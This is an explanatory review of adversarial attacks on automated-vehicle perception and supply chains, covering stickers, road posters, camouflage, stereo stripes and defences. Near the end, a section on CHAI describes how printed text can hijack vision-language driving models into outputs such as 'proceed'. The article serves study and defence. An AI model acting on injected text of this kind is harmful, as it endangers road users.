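# Adversarial attacks on self-driving perception, hardware trojans and supply-chain compromise

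## How automated vehicles see the road and where attackers can interfere

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Cameras and other sensors record the surroundings. In a step called perception, neural networks convert the recordings into a list of nearby objects, which other software uses to steer, accelerate and brake. Perception can fail by accident, for instance when fog hides a car, or an attacker can make it fail. Researchers have done this with stickers on road signs, laser pulses aimed at sensors and corrupted training data. Other attacks begin before the vehicle reaches the road, at the companies that supply its chips, trained models and software updates.

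Most of the evidence on perception comes from academic experiments on one sensor at a time. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review, covered 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025. Only a few of them attack the step at which a vehicle combines data from its sensors.

### From a sensor reading to the brakes

Suppose a van has broken down in the lane ahead. Light from the van reaches the car's camera, which outputs an image, a grid of colour values. A neural network called a detector takes the image and outputs a set of detections. Each detection has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label such as "vehicle", and a confidence score. The software discards detections whose score falls below a threshold. If the van's score is high enough, the system has one box for the van in one frame, and the camera produces many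 frames a second.

The next component, the tracker, links detections across frames. It compares each new box with the positions expected from earlier boxes, gives matching boxes a common identity, and estimates the object's speed. Trackers typically start a track only after several matching detections and keep it through a few missed detections, so a single bad frame often has no effect. A prediction module then estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds. The van has a speed of zero, so its predicted position does not change. The planner computes a path and a speed that avoid all predicted positions. In this case the plan is a gradual stop, and the controller turns it into a brake command.

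Each module relies on the output of the one before it, as Khan and colleagues stress. If the detector misses the van in frame after frame, the planner's map shows an empty lane, and the planner computes a path straight through the van. Errors do not always reach the planner. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, traces how an error in one module passes to the next or disappears. Tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. Prediction can project a position error forward in time, so that a false vehicle at medium distance becomes a predicted collision close by.

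The review therefore separates component-level success, where the attacked model gives the wrong output, from a system-level effect, where the whole vehicle behaves unsafely as a result. A paper can report a high rate of component-level success without showing any system-level effect. Zhang and colleagues also assume the modular chain described here and leave out end-to-end driving, in which one trained network maps sensor data to driving decisions. Their findings about trackers and predictors may not apply to end-to-end vehicles.

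### What each sensor measures and misses

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, so the vehicle uses it to read signs, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. It does not measure distance, which software has to infer from perspective, apparent size or several overlapping views, and it depends on light from outside. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how Tesla's camera-based driving software performs in poor visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency on crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare, fog and dust caused these failures without any attack.

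Lidar supplies its own light. The sensor emits a laser pulse, times the reflection, and computes the distance as

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time for the round trip. A pulse reflected by a van 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Repeating this in many directions gives a point cloud, a set of 3D points that traces the shape of the scene by day or night. The points thin out at long range, and heavy rain, fog or snow weakens the returns. Lidar also cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. Its dependence on timing matters for security, because a false pulse that arrives at the right moment can register as a real reflection.

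Automotive radar transmits a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency changes steadily, and mixes the echo with the signal still being sent. The difference in frequency between the two grows with distance, and how the echo changes from one chirp to the next gives the object's speed. Radar keeps working in fog and rain and measures speed directly, but its limited resolution means it may not separate a stationary van from a barrier beside it. Many cars also carry ultrasonic sensors, which time sound echoes over a few metres and serve mainly for parking.

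Because these weaknesses differ, one sensor can compensate for another. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says that its lidar and radar provide redundancy when a camera's view is limited, and that it uses short-range lidar to attach exact distances to camera images. The company is describing redundancy against weather and dirt. Redundancy against an adversary is harder to achieve, because an adversary can choose which sensor to disturb and when.

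### Early and late fusion

Software that combines several sensors' data into one estimate of the scene performs sensor fusion. The designs differ in how much processing happens before the data meet. In early fusion the system merges raw data, or features that it has computed from them, and a single network detects objects in the result. Khan and colleagues write the merged data as

$$F_{\text{early}} = [\,\phi_{\text{img}}(I)\,;\ \phi_{\text{pc}}(T \cdot PC)\,].$$

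Here $I$ is the camera image and $PC$ is the lidar point cloud. The calibration matrix $T$ converts lidar coordinates into camera coordinates. The functions $\phi$ extract features from each source, and the brackets join the two sets end to end. Terminology varies between sources. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, use "early" fusion only for merging raw data and call the merging of features "mid" fusion.

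In late fusion each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges the finished detections. It has to decide whether a lidar box $b_L$ and a camera box $b_C$ belong to the same object. A common test projects the lidar box into the image and checks whether

$$\text{IoU}(\text{Proj}(b_L),\, b_C) > \tau .$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. The designer sets the threshold $\tau$.

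The choice affects what an attacker can do. With early fusion, a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the shared representation before anything checks it, as Gupta and Passerone point out. Late fusion keeps each sensor's results separate so they can be compared, but designers must decide what the car does when they disagree. If lidar detects the van and the camera's detector does not, braking when either sensor detects an object is safe in this case. However, that rule also lets an attacker stop the car with a phantom attack on one sensor, which makes the system detect an object that is not there. Requiring both sensors to agree removes that weakness, but a hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected, then needs to defeat only one of them. Real systems weigh confidence scores instead of using such crude rules, but the trade-off remains, and some attacks target the merging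 step itself.

### Supervised and driverless vehicles

Whether a perception error hurts anyone depends partly on whether a person is also watching the road. The engineering association SAE International grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) in its standard J3016. Levels 1 and 2 count as driver assistance. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person supervises and remains the driver. At Level 3, the person may look away but has to take over when the system asks. Driverless operation, with nobody in the vehicle ready to take over, begins at Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle drives without supervision within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and Level 5 would remove those limits.

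Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance despite its name. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page says that the feature does not make the car autonomous or replace the driver. NHTSA, whose investigation covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, says FSD "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras", as quoted in CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Gupta and Passerone's survey lists a radar in Tesla's sensor suite but also calls the system vision-only. The regulator's statement is better evidence of what the driving software uses. Other supervised and partly supervised systems carry more sensors. Gupta and Passerone list at least ten cameras, a forward lidar and at least five radars for Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 DRIVE PILOT.

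Waymo's sixth-generation driverless system combines all three main sensor types, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (Waymo, 2024). Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that the company opened its Ojai vans, which carry this system, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026. Baidu's RT6 and Amazon's Zoox use the same three sensor types in different numbers.

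Tesla's Cybercab is the exception because its perception system has only cameras. Caixin's *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车投入小批量运营 技术路线之争再起* (2026) describes a renewed industry dispute over whether lidar is necessary. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the vehicle has no steering wheel or brake pedal and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Public rides reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

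A Cybercab or a Waymo van has no supervising driver who might correct the effects of an attack. Even with a driver, supervision is a weak safeguard when the software gives no warning. In the low-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system did not recognise the problem or alert the driver until immediately before impact. Vehicles also carry different combinations of sensors, which limits what any one experiment can prove. Defeating a camera network with a sticker is little evidence that the same attack would work on a vehicle that also has lidar, and lidar attacks are irrelevant to vehicles that don't use it.

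### Adversarial examples

Many of the attacks on perception rest on a property of trained networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ an input such as an image, and $y$ the correct answer. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how far the model's output lies from $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large:

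$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The condition $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ caps the size of the change, often at a level that a person would not notice. Attackers adapt the loss to their aim. In a hiding attack on the van, they would choose $\delta$ to push its confidence score below the detection threshold; in a phantom attack, they would raise the score of an object that does not exist. Physical attacks, which use objects, light or signals in the world, usually relax this cap but face other limits. A sticker may be conspicuous, but it covers only the surface that the attacker can reach, and it has to work as the vehicle's distance and viewing angle change.

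Accurate networks have such inputs partly because small changes to many pixels can add up. A model might compute its score for "vehicle" as a weighted sum of a million pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.01. An attacker who moves every pixel by the same 0.01, but always in the direction that lowers the score, shifts it by 10, a thousand times as much. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for small changes to accumulate in this way. This would explain how a network can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

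Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2019. They altered images until a network assigned them to a wrong class, labelled the images with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that do go with the class but that people do not notice. On this view, a network fails under attack because it relies on useful patterns that are easy to change. This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar patterns. The two explanations are compatible, and it is still unclear how much each contributes.

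### The scene, the sensor and the supply chain

An attacker can interfere before, at or after the point of measurement. Interfering before measurement means changing the scene, for example by putting a printed pattern on a sign or an odd-shaped object on the road. The sensors still measure accurately, but an error arises in the networks that interpret the measurement. The attacker needs access to a place that the vehicle will pass. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability required against cameras as low and give a printed patch as the example.

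Attacks on the sensor corrupt the measurement. The attacker directs light, radio waves or sound at the device, sometimes spoofing it with a false signal that it accepts as real. The attacker does not need to touch the vehicle but has to be within range at the right moment, often while the target is moving. Gupta and Passerone rated the required capability as medium for lidar and medium to high for radar.

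The supply chain can give attackers privileged access, meaning the ability to modify stored data, model parameters, software or system configurations. A supplier, or someone who has compromised one, could corrupt training data, deliver a model with hidden behaviour or add a hardware trojan, which is a hidden malicious change to a circuit. This access is harder to get than a place by the roadside, but nobody needs to be near the vehicle when the attack takes effect, and one change can reach every vehicle that uses the part. Most research has focused on sensor input instead, with 41 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed manipulating it. The other seven interfere with the processing, for example by poisoning training data.

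Attackers differ in how much they know about the model, which is separate from what access they have. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate how each part of the input affects the loss, which makes the search for $\delta$ efficient. A black-box attacker knows neither, and must either observe how the system responds to different inputs or build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

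Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely limited to cameras, while lidar and radar studies assumed white-box knowledge. This finding describes how researchers set up their experiments and doesn't measure what a real attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues do list black-box attacks on radar, but in these the attacker doesn't know the radar's waveform, rather than a network's parameters. Makers of commercial vehicles keep their models secret, so the white-box assumption seems to overstate what an outsider would know. It is much more realistic for an attacker inside the supply chain, who may have trained the model.

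## Printed patterns and written signs that mislead cameras

A perturbation that misleads a camera's neural network in a digital image usually fails once it is printed, placed on a sign, the road or another vehicle, and photographed from a moving car. Much of the research since 2017 has gone into solving this problem.

### Why a perturbation fails once printed

The changes in a digital attack can be too small for a camera to register, and printers cannot reproduce every colour in the computed pattern. Digital attacks also alter the background, which an attacker in the street does not control, and the camera's view changes as the car approaches.

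Distance alone can erase a printed pattern. For example, if a model gives four pixels in a row the weights +1, −1, +1 and −1, adding 0.1 to the first and third pixels and subtracting 0.1 from the other two raises the model's score by 0.4. From twice as far away, each camera pixel averages two neighbouring printed pixels, so the changes cancel and the score does not rise. If the image instead shifts sideways by one pixel, one change moves outside the row and the other three line up with weights of the opposite sign, so the score falls to 0.3 below its original value.

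Researchers disagreed at first about whether physical attacks threatened real systems. As *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still work after printing, but a year later Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers concluded that physical attacks were not a threat worth considering.

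### Optimising over many views

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT). An attacker using EOT chooses a range of transformations, such as rotations, changes of distance and light, and camera noise. The attacker then searches for the pattern with the best average result over random draws from that range, rather than optimising for a single image.

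Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign and compares two patterns by their loss, which is lower when the classifier is closer to giving that label. Pattern A has a loss of 0.1 up close, 3.0 from far away and 2.9 at dusk. Pattern B has losses of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in the same conditions. An attack computed only for the close-up image would select A. Expectation over transformation (EOT) compares the average losses, 2.0 for A and 0.7 for B, and selects B, which is weaker up close but works in all three conditions.

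Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. Across 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82%, gave another wrong label in 16% and labelled it a turtle in 2%. A printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso succeeded in 59% of photographs. Patterns that must work under a wider range of conditions generally need larger changes, which are easier for people to notice.

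Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same principle to road signs. They looked for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\| \;+\; S(\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\; y^*\big)\Big].$$

The most important term is the expectation $\mathbb{E}$, which averages the loss $J$ over images $x_i$ of the sign under different conditions. The loss is small when the sign classifier $f_\theta$ gives the answer the attacker wants, $y^*$. Some of the images were photographs of real signs from various distances and angles. Others came from software that changed the brightness, cropping and perspective. Eykholt and colleagues used both because synthetic changes alone can miss physical effects. The function $T_i$ moves the perturbation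 with the sign, so if the sign appears rotated by 20 degrees, the sticker does too.

$M$ is a mask, a grid with a one wherever the attacker may change the surface and a zero everywhere else. Multiplying by $M$ removes any change to the background, and an attacker can shape the permitted area to resemble graffiti. The term $\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|$ penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $S(\delta)$ penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, which gives zero if the colour matches one exactly.

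A sign of four squares illustrates how the terms trade off. Every square has a brightness of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the mask lets the attacker change two of them. One candidate darkens one square by 0.4 and brightens the other by 0.3. The size of this change is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.5$, which adds 0.05 to the total if $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the printer has only black and white, the dark square adds no printing penalty, but the other, now at 0.7, adds $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. With an average loss of 0.7 over all views, the total is 0.96. Making the second square fully white raises the size term to 0.07 but removes the printing penalty, so the total falls to 0.77 if the average loss stays the same. The search therefore selects the larger change, which the printer can reproduce.

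### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers they had trained themselves. One recognised 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German ones, and reached 95.7%. For the stationary test, they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The US classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. A different set of stickers, arranged as graffiti, succeeded in only two-thirds of the positions.

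The researchers also drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour with a smartphone camera on the car, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the wrong speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Similar stickers designed for the German classifier worked in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the frames from the drive.

These results refuted the claim that movement alone defeats physical attacks, but they depended on favourable conditions. The attack was white-box, and the researchers cropped each sign out of the image by hand before classifying it. When they used a rough random crop instead, the US classifier's rate of giving the attacker's chosen answer fell to 70%, although it was wrong in some way 90% of the time. Many of the successes were also narrow. For example, from 5 feet away at a 15-degree angle, the US classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence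 of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30.

The main objection to the sticker attack at the time was that a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. Lu and colleagues found that the stickers did not fool the leading object detectors. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did work against a detector called YOLO, and the 2019 work on traffic signs extended the approach to a real car. These stickers exploit a network that its developers trained honestly, unlike stickers that trigger a backdoor.

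### Road markings that change a car's path

A misread sign may have no effect if the car gets its speed limits from a map. Lane markings affect steering more directly. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab tried two attacks on a Tesla Model S running software version 2018.6.1. They first tried to hide a lane line from the car. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest change that worked. They concluded that the lane detector was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly hidden lines.

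Tencent Keen Security Lab then tried to exploit that tolerance. A network that can complete a worn lane line from a few fragments might also complete a line that does not exist. The researchers placed a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, steering itself, followed them as if they continued its lane and headed into the lane for oncoming traffic. This is stronger evidence than the stop-sign experiment because the whole car responded. However, the lab gave no success rate over repeated runs, and the software is now many generations old.

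The same researchers also attacked the car's automatic wipers. The patterns they had computed digitally were hard to reproduce in print, so they showed images on a television beside the car and used an optimiser to adjust them according to the car's response. Every measurement therefore included the physical effects that EOT has to model. The attack started the wipers in dry conditions. This method needs no knowledge of the network's parameters, but it does need a car of the right model and a way to read its output.

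Lane-centring attacks pose a further problem because a successful attack changes the images that follow. If a pattern on the road makes the car steer 10 centimetres to the left, the next frame shows the pattern from a different position, and it may stop working if it was optimised for the original path. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) accounted for this dependence between frames when optimising their pattern, which they disguised as dirt on the road. In their preliminary experiments, the car crossed the lane boundary in as little as 1.3 seconds.

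The full study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which the group presented at USENIX Security in 2021, tested the patches on openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance product. Across 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the attack succeeded in more than 97.5% of cases and took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than a typical driver's reaction time. Most of this evidence comes from images into which software had inserted the patch, so the high rate mainly shows how the lane detector and steering respond to the pattern. It is weaker evidence of how often a patch on a real road would look as the software assumed.

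### Phantom vehicles on the road surface

Newer camera systems estimate objects' positions in three dimensions. Many merge the images from all the cameras into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a grid of features laid out as if seen from above, and detect objects on that grid. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a phantom attack on such detectors. Its AdvRoad posters lie flat on the road and make the detector report a vehicle on top of them.

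An earlier poster by several of the same researchers worked more often but looked like abstract art. To make AdvRoad less conspicuous, Wang and colleagues trained two networks against each other. One generated posters, and the other learned to tell the posters from real road surfaces, using more than 2,000 drone photographs. The generator was trained to make posters that looked like asphalt and also caused a false vehicle detection. A final step adapted the poster to the scene.

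The researchers took images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and inserted vehicle-sized posters, 2 by 4 metres, at 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted an attack as successful if the detector placed an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

| Detector and image network | No poster | Photo of a real vehicle | AdvRoad poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
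| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.2% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

An ordinary photograph of a vehicle, with no optimisation, worked almost as well as AdvRoad against one of the six detectors. Part of the weakness is therefore that these networks classify a flat picture of a car as a real one. A camera-only system has fewer ways to rule out this error than one with lidar.

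Wang and colleagues seem to overstate the danger when they call error rates above 40% catastrophic for a driving system. They counted any detection with a confidence above 0.1, and a vehicle with a higher threshold would discard some of these phantoms. The full rates also depend on the last step, which needs the model's parameters and images of the scene. Without that step, success on the first detector in the table fell from 62.6% to 23.4%.

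The physical test used a printed poster, a camera on a small platform and a detector that the researchers had trained for that camera. The poster produced a phantom in 49.4% of images in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. The experiment included no tracker, planner or brakes.

### Camouflage against several cameras

An attack that hides a vehicle has to work from any side another car might approach. A patch on the rear door does little when the cameras see the bonnet, so researchers have turned to camouflage that covers the whole body. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents BEVCA, a camouflage designed to work against detectors that combine six cameras.

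Earlier camouflage attacks lowered the detector's confidence score, whereas BEVCA alters the bird's-eye-view map the detector uses. Lyu and colleagues rendered each simulated scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once without a car, and compared the two maps. The optimiser changed the paint to make the map with the car look more like the map of an empty road. Because the target car occupies only about 3% of the map, they compared only the area around it. Without this restriction, the camouflage had almost no effect.

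They measured the result as average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the real vehicles a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. For the detector they used to design the camouflage, the score fell from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191 with the camouflage. The best of the older camouflage patterns lowered it only to 0.559. BEVCA also worked, though less evenly, on detectors whose parameters were not used in the design. One detector's score fell from 0.721 to 0.285, but another's fell only from 0.514 to 0.381. All of these detectors belong to the same BEVFormer family as the original, which probably helped the camouflage work on them.

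Lyu and colleagues then printed the camouflage, attached it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car from various distances and directions. On three black-box detectors, two of them from a different family, the camouflage eliminated an average of 51.18% of the detections made with normal paint. A detection counted as lost when the intersection over union (IoU) of its box and the true box was below 0.5, so a car that was detected but poorly located could count as hidden, even though a planner might well brake for it. The camouflage also fits only one vehicle shape, and the researchers leave to later work how much lighting and print distortion reduce its effect. It does not alter the car's shape, which a lidar would still measure.

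### Stripes that distort stereo depth

Some systems estimate distance with a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras a known distance apart. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. If the difference in position, called the disparity, is $d$ pixels, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the spacing between the cameras. To find $d$, the software has to identify the same point in both images. Regular stripes make this ambiguous, because every stripe looks like its neighbours.

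Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are half a metre apart. The back of a van 20 metres away then has a disparity of 25 pixels. If the van carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 20 and 30 match the pattern as well as 25 does. An error of one stripe would therefore put the van at 25 or 16.7 metres.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities have shown that repeating patterns can cause distance errors in a range of stereo sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The pattern did not have to fill the scene. Sara Rampazzi, who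 led the work, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the error without an attacker.

Unlike the stickers on the stop sign, the stripes do not rely on the particular weights of a trained network. The images themselves are ambiguous, and an attacker can predict the ambiguity without access to any model. This makes the attack more plausible against a car whose software is secret. It is less clear how often the attack succeeds, since the university's account gives no success rates and the researchers will not present the study until November 2026.

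*DepthVanish* (2025) also exploits the difficulty stereo networks have with repetitive areas. In its experiments, plainly repeated textures worked well in digital images but poorly as printed patches. Adding regular gaps between the repeated elements made the printed attack much stronger. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, covered an object's entire surface with an optimised texture instead of attaching a flat patch.

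Rampazzi's team has proposed two fixes. A conventional algorithm can recognise a repeated pattern and avoid selecting one of several equally good matches. The car would then have no depth estimate for that surface and would need another source of distance there. For neural networks, the team changed the model so that it responds differently to such patterns, rather than training it on more examples of them.

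### Signs that a driving model reads as instructions

All of these patterns are meaningless to a person, but an attack called CHAI (Command Hijacking Against Embodied AI) uses plain words. It targets vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. A driving system of this kind might be given camera images and asked what the car should do next, and answer that it should slow down for a pedestrian. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) says that such models increasingly power robots and vehicles.

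A vision-language model processes words in the image together with words in the operator's question, and it has no dependable way to separate the operator's instructions from a sentence that happens to be in view. Suppose someone holds up a sign saying "Proceed" beside a crossing with people on it. A conventional sign classifier would have no category for the sign and ignore it, but a vision-language model can read it and may answer "proceed".

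CHAI, an attack developed by a team led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie at UC Santa Cruz, automatically searches for wording that changes a model's decision and also varies how the text looks. The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked* (2026) shows a simulated case in which small changes to wording and colour turned a failed attack into a successful one. CHAI succeeded in 81.8% of attempts against DriveLM, a vision-language model for driving. The researchers also attacked models for landing drones and for tracking objects from the air.

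Written signs largely avoid the printing problem. A stop-sign sticker depends on fine patterns that distance and angle can destroy, whereas lettering is designed to be readable from a distance, at an angle and in poor light. A network good enough to read real road signs will read a false one under the same conditions. Written signs also give the attacker some control over what the vehicle does, while hiding and phantom attacks only remove or add an object.

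The 81.8% figure, however, applies to one component rather than a whole car. DriveLM is a research model that answers questions about driving scenes, and the experiment measured whether its answer changed. A car might have a separate collision check that blocks "proceed" when there is a pedestrian ahead. The team also tested printed signs on a miniature robot car, which shows that the text can still work when read through a real camera and can affect a moving machine. But the robot was small and slow and had no traffic around it, so the test reveals little about how a full-size car with other sensors and safety checks would behave.

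Developers also cannot train the model to ignore written text, because drivers have to obey temporary signs such as "Road closed" or "Use left lane". The system would need to judge whether a sign is official from its shape, its position or a map of known roadworks, and an attacker can copy at least the shape.

### Training on attacked images

The most common defence, adversarial training, shows the network adversarial examples during training together with the correct answers. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) uses a version that covers several transformations of each image. The basic form is

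$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the most harmful change to each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to answer correctly despite it. If the inner search takes ten steps, each update of the network requires about eleven times the usual computation. Accuracy on ordinary images also tends to fall. When Aleksander Madry and colleagues established the method in 2017, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Under a strong attack, the trained network was right only 45.8% of the time.

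For physical patterns, the results depend heavily on whether the attacker can respond to the defense. Wang and colleagues retrained their detectors on examples of the posters, which cut the older abstract poster's success rate from as high as 91% to below 2%. AdvRoad still succeeded about 20% of the time, probably because its generator can produce more varied posters than the detector can learn. After Lyu and colleagues retrained on 500 images of their camouflaged car, the main detector's average precision recovered from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its original level, but the weakest of the other detectors recovered only from 0.381 to 0.416.

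The recovery for camouflage is weaker evidence than it looks. The detectors were tested on the same camouflage they had trained on, while a real attacker could optimise a new one against the improved model. Some of the gain may also come from extra training on simulated scenes. One of the models Lyu and colleagues retrained scored higher on camouflaged cars after retraining (0.614) than on normally painted cars before it (0.509), which resistance to camouflage alone cannot explain.

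An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and many defences fail against one. In 2018 Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and completely defeated six of them. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) gives a recent example from driving, in which scratches on a camera lens distort depth estimates. Adversarial training failed once the researchers re-optimised the attack for the hardened model.

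### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer, so defenders don't need to predict the attacker's next pattern. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2021, obtains this proof by covering parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

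PatchCleanser masks different parts of an image in turn and compares the classifier's outputs. If a stop sign has an adversarial patch, most masks leave the patch visible and the classifier outputs "Speed Limit 45", but the mask that covers the patch produces "Stop". PatchCleanser then keeps that mask in place and adds each of the other masks, one at a time. The output remains "Stop" every time because the patch is already hidden, so the system accepts it. A wrong output cannot pass the same test, because one of the added masks will cover the patch and produce a different output. The proof holds for any image that the classifier would get right without the patch under every possible pair of masks.

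On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ordinary images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it could prove that no square patch covering 2% of the image would change the correct answer. But with 36 masks, even an image without a patch needs 36 passes through the network, which is a heavy load for a car that must process many frames a second from several cameras.

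The proof holds against any adaptive attack as long as its assumptions are met, but real roads may not meet them. An attacker could use a larger patch, or spread several stickers over a sign as Eykholt and colleagues did. Masking fails against full-vehicle camouflage because a mask large enough to cover the pattern also covers the car. A distant stop sign may take up less than 2% of the image. Xiang and colleagues later extended masking to object detectors with ObjectSeeker, which certifies protection against hiding attacks but offers no comparable guarantee against phantoms.

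### Checks over time

A car receives a stream of images, so it can also compare each result with earlier ones. Eykholt and colleagues expected vehicles to take a majority vote over several frames. Whether this helps depends on how strong the attack is. If a pattern fools the network in 19.5% of frames, as the indoor AdvRoad poster did, and the frames are independent, it fools the network in a majority of five frames only about 5% of the time. At the 84.8% rate that the stop-sign stickers achieved, the same vote raises the attacker's chances to 97%. Consecutive real frames are too similar to be independent, so voting does less in practice to suppress even weak attacks.

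Waiting for more frames also delays the response to real obstacles. At ten frames a second, a five-frame vote takes half a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres. The AdvRoad phantoms appear only 7 to 10 metres away. A system that flagged objects as suspicious for appearing suddenly at such close range could also flag a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

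Detectors that use earlier frames directly seem slightly better protected. AdvRoad's success rate was 49.1% against BEVDet4D, which extends BEVDet with information from past frames, compared with 62.6% against the BEVDet versions with the same image network. The lower rate is still far too high for the extra frames to count as a defence.

Trackers filter out brief errors, but they can also be attacked. Yunhan Jia and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attack aimed only at the detector had to succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect the tracks. They then designed an attack that shifted an object's box slightly in a chosen direction, so that the tracker calculated a false velocity and kept using it after the attack stopped. In tests on recorded driving, this attack succeeded nearly every time and needed only three manipulated frames on average. Those tests altered the images digitally, and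 a printed pattern would be harder to time so precisely.

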